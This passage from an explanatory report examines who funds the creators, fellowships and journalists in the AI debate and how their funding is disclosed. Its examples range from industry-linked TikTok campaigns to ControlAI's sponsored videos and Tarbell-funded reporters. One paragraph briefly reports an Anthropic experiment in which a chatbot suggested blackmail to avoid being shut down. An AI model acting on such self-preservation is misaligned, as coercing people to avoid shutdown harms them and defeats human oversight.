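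Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars from sales to China. Creators also promoted its letter on open-weight AI and an interview with Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November. The Midas Project found no conclusive evidence connecting the company to the payments. TechRadar reported that Nvidia, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action did not respond to requests for comment.

It's also unlikely that a single client paid for all the promotions. A common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and out of step with the Trump administration. Build American AI, whose main known backer takes money from OpenAI's president, would have been an odd sponsor for that message. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety position on AI. Urban Legend seems to sell its creators' reach to whoever pays, sometimes to clients who disagree with each other.

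The campaigns also used fear of China in opposite ways. The TikTok scripts said that China was trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, while the posts on X said that selling China advanced American chips would keep the United States ahead. Someone can hold both views if they believe that Chinese companies would otherwise build their own chips. But the first argument suits companies that build AI models and want less regulation, and the second suits a company that sells chips. Viewers who saw only patriotic posts about beating China could not work this out without knowing who had paid for them.

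### The investigators' own interests

The Midas Project, which campaigns on AI safety, has a long-running dispute with OpenAI. It co-led a petition accusing the company of abandoning its safety mission, and OpenAI later subpoenaed it. Its director, Tyler Johnston, discussed the subpoena on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group. Johnston also wrote the January article on the chip bill and, with the journalist Taylor Lorenz, the piece on meme accounts. That piece links the super PAC to anonymous accounts that mocked its opponents. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its papers and switched to AI around the time the group began campaigning. The timing is suggestive but would be thin evidence on its own.

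Much of what the public knows about the industry's undisclosed campaigns comes from one small group of its critics, the Midas Project. In a funding appeal in late 2024, the group said that its money came mainly from individual donors and that its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the source of that year's money. The Midas Project isn't on the 2025 list of grants, which covers most but not all of them.

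The Midas Project says on its donation page that it takes no money from the companies it monitors or from their leaders. That policy rules out the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't identify the individual donors. American charities' public filings generally leave out donors' names, so the group can keep them private, much as Build American AI can.

Readers still have to trust the two groups to different degrees. The Midas Project published its data on the Urban Legend links, so anyone can check where a link goes without trusting the group. Its interests matter more for its judgements, such as whether a promoted article counts as pro-industry, and for its choice of which side's creators to investigate.

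## Creators paid by AI safety groups

AI safety groups pay creators too, and it is usually easier to find out which group paid for a video. ControlAI mentions its collaborations when it asks for donations, and the organisers of creator fellowships let reporters visit. The groups' donors are harder to identify, and some are as private as Build American AI's.

The funders' requirements for creators vary widely. ControlAI pays for individual videos about its own cause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives grants for projects. The Frame Fellowship requires creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long residential camp, told creators they didn't have to mention AI.

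### ControlAI's sponsored videos

ControlAI has almost no audience of its own on YouTube. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. The SciShow episode it sponsored had 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration had 1.6 million.

*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) counts 14 videos made with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. SciShow probably accounts for about two-fifths of those subscribers. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) describes the 14 collaborations as "a mix of paid and free" but doesn't say which were which. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) A creator who worked with ControlAI unpaid therefore has no easy way to prove it.

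Miotti and his co-authors say openly that they approach creators, journalists and academics because most people rely on "trusted voices" for complex issues and don't work everything out from scratch. This is true of most subjects, and it is the best argument for telling viewers when a creator has been paid.

Miotti and colleagues also argue that governments will accept the downsides of banning superintelligence only if the pressure seems to be "coming from many places", because they will ignore a small faction. ControlAI therefore tries to make the concern widespread, which is an ordinary aim for a campaign. But a legislator who sees several popular channels raise the same danger in one year will overestimate how many people reached that view independently, unless each video names ControlAI as its sponsor.

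Viewers of the SciShow episode *We've Lost Control of AI* could at least see that ControlAI was involved. The presenter, Hank Green, recommended the group at the end, and the description encouraged viewers to sign up for its campaign tools, according to an essay on fromjason.xyz. The essay objects that the video "itself is the advertisement", unlike an ordinary sponsorship, in which someone reviewing tablets pauses to sell a screen protector.

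When a sponsor buys one minute of a video, viewers can see where the advert starts and ends, and can trust the rest as much as they normally would. If the sponsor pays for the whole episode, however, the presenter may have chosen the subject because of the fee. A closing recommendation can also sound like the presenter's own, so viewers of an episode that ControlAI paid for need to be told so, preferably before it begins.

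SciShow also worked with FLI on *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*. The video's description begins with a notice that the channel produced the episode "in partnership with the Future of Life Institute", then links to the institute's article on why people might not be able to switch off a dangerous AI. The notice gives the sponsor's full name in the first line, an improvement on Steph Grasso's aspartame captions. But "partnership" is as vague as ControlAI's "partnered", and the disclosure would still fall short of what FTC staff asked of Grasso if the video itself had no matching notice.

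### Who chose the words

In the ControlAI episode, Green cited the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chief executives of leading AI companies signed it. Green read it out almost word for word but left out "extinction", as did the video's description. fromjason.xyz suggests that the omission may have been calculated to worry viewers enough to click through to ControlAI but not enough to ask questions.

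ControlAI's policy makes it unlikely that the group had full control of the script. Miotti and colleagues write that ControlAI communicates only about extinction, and that it counts staff time spent on topics such as job losses as a failure. They also criticise AI companies for avoiding the word "extinction". A sponsor with that policy and full control of the script would have kept the word in. It seems more likely that SciShow had the final say, or that ControlAI gave way. This is an inference from one missing word, and the contract that could confirm it isn't public.

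Green may also have dropped the word because he doesn't expect extinction. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he took all the points of view seriously but leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and called himself a very optimistic person. He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel, with guests including critics of AI companies' hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts extinction.

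Someone who holds that view can honestly tell viewers that companies don't fully control their AI systems and that governments should act. The FTC's honest-opinion rule would probably allow this, even if the rule covered charities. But viewers who followed the link arrived at a ControlAI page whose first sentence mentions extinction, a prediction Green doubts. Even a perfect sponsorship label would not have disclosed his doubts. Green could have stated them in one sentence of the video, but they appeared in a newspaper about five months later.

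Rational Animations gave ControlAI much more influence over its video, whose script Miotti co-wrote. According to *RA x ControlAI video*, the channel's post on the forum LessWrong, the script adapts key points from The Compendium, an online document about AI extinction risk. The video ends by asking viewers to support or join ControlAI. Of these deals, this one gave the speaker the least independence and had the fullest public account of who wrote what. But that account appeared on LessWrong, whose readers already follow the subject and were the least likely to be misled.

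One LessWrong commenter praised the video but disliked the ending, arguing that viewers who trusted the channel might follow ControlAI into later campaigns and feel betrayed if those turned out to be manipulative. The commenter cited ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes, which they believed was really a way to slow AI down. Miotti and colleagues call that campaign sincere and say the group has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024. Outsiders can't settle a dispute about motives, but lending a channel's reputation to a sponsor is a concern whether or not the campaign was sincere. Rational Animations agreed that general advice on what to do would have aged better.

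Commenters also found two errors. The video used a theorem about what neural networks can represent to support the claim that a large enough AI could do any intellectual task a person can. The theorem doesn't cover how well networks learn, and many simpler mathematical tools have the same property. The channel later accepted most of this criticism, though the script's main author did not. The channel also wrote that the founders of every top AI company had spoken out about extinction, and a commenter pointed out that DeepSeek's founder had not. The channel explained that it wrote the line before DeepSeek became a top lab.

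Both look like honest mistakes, but they made the sponsor's case sound stronger and got through several rounds of feedback. Reviewers who already agree with a conclusion are less likely to question the arguments for it, so creators have a practical reason to show sponsored scripts to someone who disagrees with the sponsor.

### Grants and fellowships

FLI launched a digital media accelerator in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. A year at that rate would cover 30 projects at an average of $40,000 each. A grant like this probably affects wording less than a commission does, because applicants propose their own ideas, though FLI still chooses which ones to fund. Grants are also harder to label, because one may support a series or a whole channel, and someone who starts with the ninth video won't see a notice on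 the first.

For eight weeks, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. During the fellowship, 60% of their content had to be about AI's impact on society. Fellows could choose the theme, from workplace automation to catastrophe, and could apparently have met the quota with videos arguing that talk of extinction is overblown. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts as JatGPT to an audience that is about 70% women, covers AI mostly through work and jobs.

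The quota could still mislead followers even if everything in the videos was true, because someone who saw a favourite creator turn to AI for two months might have concluded that the creator had become worried about it. Frame's rule does make labelling simpler than it was for Chorus, where nobody could say exactly which videos the monthly fee was for. A Frame video that counted towards the 60% needed a label, while one that didn't, such as a recipe, could go without.

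In September 2025 Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed a paid, full-time, three-month programme for 20 people. It described the opportunity as "attention arbitrage", meaning that viewers' time was cheap to obtain.

Plz Don't Kill Us was the loosest of these arrangements. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free for July 2026 at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that is popular with people worried about AI. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that fellows had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject, as long as the video wasn't negligently misinformed or needlessly cruel. Anyone who missed a midnight deadline had to leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on extinction risk from AI, paid part of the cost.

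The organisers worked hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to post about AI. One of them, Ronny Fernandez, said that such a programme becomes an indoctrination camp by accident unless its organisers try hard to prevent it. The organisers also had a long-term aim of building connections with large creators they had helped to emerge. Another organiser, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, said these connections were valuable: "If we ever need to call on them, then we can."

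The organisers told a reporter this, so both creators and viewers could read it. But no disclosure label suits the arrangement. A fellow who filmed a joke about wedding cake in July had nothing to disclose. If the same person has a million followers in 2028 and makes a video about extinction because a friend from the camp asked, nobody will have paid for that video, and a month's free lodging two years earlier will seem too remote to mention. The closest equivalent of Open Payments would be for MIRI and similar funders to publish lists of the creators they have supported.

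The camp also had a reason to look for new speakers. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows and has advised MIRI on communications, told the reporter that people who warn about AI are too close to Silicon Valley and use AI more than anyone else. Wyn, one of the fellows, said that audiences distrust tech executives who talk "like a robot", and that many people in AI safety sound the same. It makes sense for a group that audiences distrust to find speakers they like better, and for those audiences to want to know that the group was involved, as with the United Nations and Team Halo.

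### What the money buys

ControlAI measures success by what people do after they watch. It says that 180,000 people subscribe to its emails and that about 30,000 have contacted their lawmakers, sending more than 200,000 messages. About 2% of subscribers respond when it emails them asking them to contact lawmakers. These are the group's own figures, and it doesn't report how many people came from sponsored videos. They are still more informative than anything Build American AI has published about its half a million supporters, because they include how many people acted when asked.

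The videos are also part of a lobbying operation. ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff on the need to ban superintelligence. American lobbying law does not cover fees paid to creators whose viewers then write to Congress, just as it did not cover the broadband industry's spending on comments.

Funders in this field also want to know how much attention a dollar buys. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to calculate it for YouTube channels. They posted their estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money or careers. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

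views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience score is higher for viewers the funder particularly wants to reach, such as computer science students who might go into AI safety research. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys its message compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI risk. Alignment ranges from 1, for exactly the message the funder wants, to −1, for its opposite.

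A ten-minute video with 100,000 views gets about 330,000 viewer-minutes if viewers watch a third of it on average. Multiplying by an audience score of 4, fidelity of 0.5 and alignment of 1 gives 660,000 adjusted viewer-minutes, or 150 per dollar if the video cost $4,400 to make. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels get roughly 150 to 300 per dollar. They also estimate that promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advert about 24 after an adjustment for its American audience. Neither of these two estimates includes the cost of making the video.

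The alignment score implies that a hands-off grant may not leave speakers independent. A video that gives only half of the funder's message is worth half as much, and one that argues against it has negative value. A funder who followed the formula would never need to edit a script, because it would fund creators who already agreed and drop any who changed their minds. Viewers would see only the ones who remained. The tobacco lawyers selected their consultants in much the same way, although they also concealed the client. Abramovitch and Chen published their scores and invited readers to substitute their own, so anyone can see the preference for agreement.

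The numbers are uncertain. The creator of The Inside View, a channel that interviews AI researchers, replied that the estimate undercounted his TikTok viewing time by a factor of ten. Abramovitch answered that he had asked for the figure and received only view counts, so he multiplied them by an average. They also disagreed about cost, because Abramovitch counted weeks of unpaid work at the creator's usual rate. Abramovitch based the scores partly on asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and he found nearly all of these people at two gathering places for the community in San Francisco. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a response to the estimate, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if funders want people to act.

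In the same exchange, The Inside View's creator said that some AI safety podcasts had paid to promote their episodes, and that one sign of this was a very low ratio of likes to views, such as 50 likes on a video with 20,000 views. Abramovitch saw no problem, because the advertising is included in the cost. That is right for a funder's accounts, but viewers treat a high view count as a sign that other people chose to watch, and the page doesn't show that some of the views were bought. Bought views mislead people about popularity much as Steyer's bulk posts did, though on a smaller scale.

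The formula has no term for whether viewers know who paid. Adding one would probably not change funders' decisions. If a prominent label made a video half as persuasive, which is a pessimistic guess, 150 viewer-minutes per dollar would be worth 75, still three times the Super Bowl figure. All these numbers rest on subjective scores, but a group that believes them can't easily argue that a label would reduce a video's value too much.

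### The donors behind the sponsors

ControlAI's *About Us* page lists nine staff members but no donors, so critics who call its funding opaque are right on this point. The group is a nonprofit company in Britain and, like Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) in the United States.

The list would probably be short, since Miotti and colleagues invite gifts of $100,000 or more and write that the group isn't currently set up to receive smaller ones. Each donor to such a group matters more than a donor to a charity with 10,000 supporters, both to the group and to a viewer who wonders about its motives. Some donors would refuse to be named, but Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page names others in the same field, including Jaan Tallinn, who gave $600,000 in January 2025. Epoch does research and doesn't campaign, which probably makes it easier for its donors to agree to be named.

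A video can also have funders beyond the sponsor it names. Abramovitch and Chen found grants to Rational Animations of $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The channel told them it had spent about $4.4 million in total. A viewer who learned that ControlAI had partnered on one video would still not know that AI safety donors had paid for most of the channel.

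The largest donors also have ties to AI companies. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. The newspaper didn't report how much either still holds. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, as by far the biggest funder of AI safety work. It also lists a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and whose team for making society resilient to AI works under an OpenAI co-founder.

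It isn't clear which way a donor's stake in Anthropic would bias a paid video. Rules that burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic would raise the value of its shares, while a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI wants, would presumably lower it. If donors' investments affect the field, they are more likely to do so by leading groups to avoid certain proposals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, doesn't believe that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many of them are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them badly. Readers couldn't learn from a label on a video which proposals a group had avoided, but a published list of donors would at least help them work out where to look.

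Public First Action, which Brad Carson co-leads, works mainly through adverts and election committees. Anthropic gave it $20 million, saying publicly that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. The gift came on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. Public First Action nevertheless passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. Transformer reported that if the group respected the condition, all of that money came from other donors, whom it won't name. Anthropic's gift could still have helped indirectly by paying for other work, which would have freed the anonymous money for elections.

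Six people gave directly to the super PACs, and their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and another Anthropic researcher. The largest individual donor was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000 to counter the industry's spending. Cohen said that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard", and it is, but the practice doesn't help voters see where the money came from.

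Transformer considers this worse than Build American AI's secrecy, because that nonprofit was not passing money to election committees. It also suggests that issue groups that only hold events or run polls have less need to name their donors. That argument is stronger for a group that publishes under its own name than for one that pays someone whose followers trust them for unrelated reasons, because those followers have never had cause to look into the group.

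### The critics' case and the groups' reply

Critics on the left and right accuse AI safety groups of serving AI companies. Super PACs backed by the industry say that "doomers" promote rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, who talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", has an interest in this dispute because he recently launched his own AI super PAC. On the left, fromjason.xyz argues that talk of extinction helps a few billionaires win licensing rules that would eliminate open-source competitors.

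Carl Brown, who makes the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, says that ControlAI approached him about a collaboration and that he disliked what he found when he looked into the group. In *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, Brown rejects the SciShow episode's comparison of AI development with the Manhattan Project and says that hypothetical extinction distracts people from disinformation and companies' accountability. Viewers saw the creators who accepted ControlAI's offers, but they learned about Brown's refusal only because he publicised it.

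ControlAI's demand for a ban fits poorly with the charge that it works for the industry. Miotti and colleagues also criticize Anthropic for softening its public warnings and OpenAI's Sam Altman for sidestepping a senator's question about extinction. The fromjason.xyz essay also contains at least one factual error. It denies that multiple Nobel laureates signed the statement Green cited, but Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, signed it.

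Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that spending by the opposing camps had polarised the field. She said officials now treat AI safety as a side to support or oppose, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. The newspaper also reported that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. ControlAI's warnings are mainly about systems that nobody has built yet, so they conflict with this view less than they seem to, but a frightening video can easily obscure the difference between future and imminent danger.

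The groups reply that the public hasn't heard the warning. Miotti speaks of a "massive awareness gap", and the plan he co-wrote says that most lawmakers had never had anyone explain the extinction risk to them. About half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefs go on to support its campaign. That is impressive, but lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the idea than those who decline. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. People might rank it there because they have never heard the argument or because they have heard it and don't believe it, and paid videos can do much only about the first.

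Creators may exaggerate even without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video performed poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. A funder that pays for viewing time rewards this kind of title change, as YouTube's algorithm does.

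Chris Hall, who interviewed makers of fact-based YouTube videos for his PhD, lists clear disclosure of sponsorship among their shared norms, alongside accuracy and open sources (UTS, 2026). These norms are voluntary, and Hall thinks audiences enforce them best. In July 2026, viewers noticed that Hank Green had read out a phrase written by AI, and many felt betrayed. Green admitted relying on AI for scripts and published five rules for his future work. The rules cover AI-written text, AI images, sources and links, and in one he promises that the thesis of every video will come from a human. None of the rules covers sponsors, and a thesis supplied by a human sponsor would meet that requirement.

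## Journalists and researchers funded by parties with a stake in AI

Donors who worry about AI also pay for journalism about it. Readers have better reason to trust a reporter at NBC News than a YouTube creator, because the reporter works under editors and ethics rules. But many newsrooms are short of money, and some now host reporters paid by outside donors. Some of these donors hold strong views on AI, and some own shares in an AI company.

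### The Tarbell Center's fellows

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, trains reporters for three months, places them in a newsroom for nine and pays their salaries. Its hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and CBS News. Fellows who start in 2027 will earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000, according to Tarbell's *Fellowship* page. In 2025 Tarbell offered at most $50,000 for the nine months.

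Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, adds up nearly $26 million in gifts since 2022. Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy, gave 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn gave 8%, so about 97% came from two early investors in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $150,000, or 0.6%. Tarbell refuses money from the leading AI companies but not from people who own shares in them, as the anonymous newsletter writer amuse complains in *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*

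Tarbell's choice of fellows may matter more than anything it tells them afterwards. Its call for 2025 fellows, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later Tarbell asked for people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. Its fundraising page on Manifund lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI, meaning AI that would reshape society, among the problems in the field. Tarbell says it judges applicants on their journalism and their knowledge of AI, not their ideology, and the host newsrooms interview candidates too. The fellows could still lean one way as a group, because people already worried about AI were the most likely to see the 2025 call and feel invited by it.

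### The NBC News story

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC, pointing out that Tarbell paid the reporter and that FLI, one of the groups in the story, helped fund Tarbell. NBC added a notice about the connection to the article without announcing the change.

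OpenAI declined to comment on its complaint. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Coefficient Giving also said it had no involvement in coverage decisions.

According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated about who had funded the reporter. Nothing suggests that the story was wrong, but a reader judging how it treated FLI would want to know that FLI's money had helped support the reporter. NBC told readers this only after OpenAI complained.

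The notice may also have made the connection sound bigger than it was. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, it described FLI as a partial funder of Tarbell, but FLI's gift comes to less than 2% of Tarbell's income, even without counting the $16.8 million that Coefficient Giving added in February 2026.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, also reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. This is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because reporters without Tarbell's money also write about deepfakes and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Tani noted that some fellows' scoops were positive about AI and others were critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

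Independent commentators are scarce in this field. Tani's article in Semafor acknowledged that the outlet had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined Tani's request for an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### How a newsroom firewall works

A firewall separates the people who raise money from the people who decide what to cover. A newsroom might accept a grant to cover a broad subject, such as AI policy, under written terms that give the donor no right to assign, read or change a story before publication. The American Press Institute's *Nonprofit newsrooms guiding principles* also recommend that the newsroom approach the donor first where possible. If the donor approaches first, the subject should preferably be one the newsroom already covers or has been seeking money for.

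Tarbell's donors have no say over its fellows, and Tarbell has no say over the editors at the newsrooms that host them. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Semafor that the fellows worked under those outlets' own editors.

The policies all keep donors out of editing but differ on what to tell readers. The Allbritton Journalism Institute (AJI) has adopted the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, a membership body for American newsrooms. The Examination's *Policies* follows the same standards and adds its own rules. *Editorial standards and ethics* is the policy of Transformer, the AI publication that Tarbell owns. Transformer has investigated both the industry's "grassroots" list and the safety side's secret donors.

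| Policy | Donors readers can look up | Notice on the story itself |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Nonprofit News standards, as adopted by AJI | Anyone who gives $5,000 or more a year | No rule |
| The Examination | Anyone who gives $5,000 or more a year; it avoids anonymous gifts | Partners in a joint project and any money behind it, at the top of the story or on a separate page |
| Transformer | Coefficient Giving as main funder, with a link to the others | Whenever a story covers a funder or interviews someone who works for one |

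Transformer's rule would have required a notice on a story like NBC's. The Institute for Nonprofit News standards would not have, although a reader could have found FLI on a list of donors. The Center for Investigative Reporting's *Editorial Standards and Practices* go furthest, because they call for disclosing "any reasonably perceived conflict" in the story.

Some evidence suggests that editorial firewalls work. Chris Arsenault, a journalism professor in Ontario, surveyed Canadian local reporters whose jobs depended on government grants. None could name a story they had dropped or reframed because of the money, though about two-thirds worried that it could look like a conflict of interest, according to Renton Reporter's *Canadian research finds that, no, government support doesn’t skew news* (2026). Several did describe interference by advertisers. The survey relies on reporters noticing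 their own caution and admitting it, and most of them worked for small-town papers, so it is weak evidence about national reporters who cover AI companies.

A firewall also doesn't stop a donor from choosing the subject. If a foundation pays for a reporter on AI risk, the newsroom will publish more about AI risk than it otherwise would, even if every article is fair. Under its *Guiding principles for our nonprofit newsroom*, The Badger Project reviews whether to accept money for a beat, especially when the donor has an interest in related policy.

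### Missing notices and the $10 million pledge

On 9 November 2026 Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called on Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive, arguing that Huang had misled employees and investors about a personal relationship. Huang resigned three days later, and the board reappointed him on 23 November. *Follow The Money* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom Bunker, objected that Hashim's piece had no funding note.

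Transformer's policy did not require a disclosure, because Nvidia isn't a funder. But Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls on chip sales to China and Nvidia has fought them, while Transformer's main funder is the philanthropy of Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. A rule that applies only when a story mentions a funder misses stories about the opponents of a company in which the funder has a stake. The connection between Moskovitz and Hashim's article is indirect, and nothing suggests that anyone used it to influence the article, but Transformer could have disclosed it in one sentence.

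The writer amuse noticed that four current Tarbell fellows published articles about the Huang affair in four outlets the day after Hashim's, and took this as a sign of a campaign. But Tarbell had 24 fellows at work by amuse's count, and it is not surprising that four of 24 AI reporters wrote about that week's biggest AI story. amuse makes a better argument that because notices appear on one story at a time, readers can't see from them how many newsrooms share a funder.

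In October 2026 the Tarbell Center pledged to spend at least $10 million by the end of 2027 on reporting teams, new outlets and series. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the center as close to the AI safety movement. The first grants were $250,000 to an investigative team at the American public broadcaster NPR and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the center's priorities, including AI companies' conduct and lobbying, AI in China and AI's "transformative potential". Recipients keep editorial control.

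*Machine Gods* comes out twice a week in partnership with NPR. In NPR's announcement (2026), Roose complained that most AI coverage was "either cheerleading or doomsaying". Tarbell announced its grant about two weeks before the first episode, but people who find the podcast later will not have seen that announcement, and few listeners look at an episode's web page. In an episode on 18 November, Newton told listeners that the guest, Ben Buchanan, advised Anthropic, and that Newton's fiancé worked there. A similar spoken disclosure would suit the Tarbell grant, at least in episodes about Anthropic or its rivals.

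AI companies also give money to newsrooms. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft offered up to $10 million, half of it in software and credits, to five American news organisations, each of which would hire an AI fellow for two years. Engadget's *OpenAI and Microsoft are funding $10 million in grants for AI-powered journalism* lists The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Seattle Times among them. The fellows build tools rather than report, so the money is less directly tied to coverage. The Seattle Times is now also one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms, so it has ties to funders on both sides of the argument about AI.

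### Jasmine Sun and the Omidyar Network

The Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, pays freelance journalists to be "reporters in residence". In January 2026 it named nine, including Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter about AI and Silicon Valley (Omidyar Network, 2026). Sun was to cover the "communities, values, and subcultures" behind the AI industry. According to *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, the residents were to publish a story a month for six months, for $8,000 a month and $2,000 in travel money. They kept full editorial control.

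Omidyar Network makes investments as well as grants. In 2024 it bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX and announced the purchase on its website (Omidyar Network, 2024). ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* put the network's share of the deal at $1.5 million.

On 17 November 2026 The New York Times announced it had hired Sun to write for its opinion section, including a weekly AI newsletter. The next day, as Anthropic set the price for its stock market launch, the paper published Sun's essay about a year of conversations with the company's employees. The essay discussed whether Anthropic could keep to its safety mission as a public company, but did not mention the Omidyar money. These details come from *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of a report by ZeroHedge, a partisan American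 site. The summary puts the value of Omidyar's stake at more than $55 million on the first day of trading, about 37 times what the network paid.

Sun had also received a grant from Tarbell. Crosson said the grant had paid for an August article about data centres, which disclosed the grant, and not for the Times essay. The Omidyar Network said its residents had complete editorial autonomy. ZeroHedge's report included no reply from the Times. There is no direct evidence that any investor influenced the essay.

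The Omidyar connection gives the stronger case for a notice. The essay was about the values of people inside an AI company, which is close to what the network had paid Sun to study, and the residency took up half of the year that the essay drew on. The network also had a stake in the essay's central question, because it had a financial interest in the company and described its investment as support for safe and responsible AI.

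It's harder to say which way the money would have swayed Sun. The network is also trying to reduce Silicon Valley's control over AI, and it funds advocates of regulation, according to AP's *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder’s philanthropy* (2026). Sun was open about the residency. On the newsletter's "about" page, Sun thanked the Omidyar Network by name and denied belonging to any "camp" in the AI debate, though a Times reader would have had to go to that separate website to find this out.

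### Where the notice belongs, and for how long

A funding notice takes little space in an article. Where its report on the Anthropic shares first mentions the foundations, ImpactAlpha disclosed in brackets that two of them had sponsored its projects and that one was an investor in ImpactAlpha. Putting a notice on every article by a funded reporter would be excessive, though. If a Tarbell fellow reviews a new phone, FLI's gift to Tarbell is irrelevant, and readers who see the same notice on every article will stop reading it.

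A reporter's own page can list every grant without crowding any article, but like the register of drug company payments, it informs only people who look it up. A list kept by the funder also shows which other journalists took the same money. For example, Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* lists Taylor Lorenz, who co-wrote the article linking the AI industry's super PAC to anonymous meme accounts. Some donors can still go unnamed. Report for America also places reporters in newsrooms, and its *Fundraising Guidelines* promise the names of donors of $5,000 or more only on request, and not if the donor wants anonymity.

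So disclosure seems to belong in the article when a funder, or a major donor behind it, has a stake in that particular story. Other funding can be disclosed in the other two places. Editors would need to know about the grants to apply this rule. Transformer requires freelancers to report possible conflicts to their editor, who then decides whether to tell readers.

None of these policies sets an end date for the duty to disclose. Medical journals ask authors about the previous 36 months, and a 36-month rule would have covered both disputes. Sun's residency ended about four months before the essay, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates FLI's gift to 2024, about a year before the NBC story. A period of a few months would be too short for freelancers, who may hope for another grant from the same funder. Share ownership is a separate matter, since the Omidyar Network's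 stake in Anthropic grew after it stopped paying Sun.

### FrontierMath

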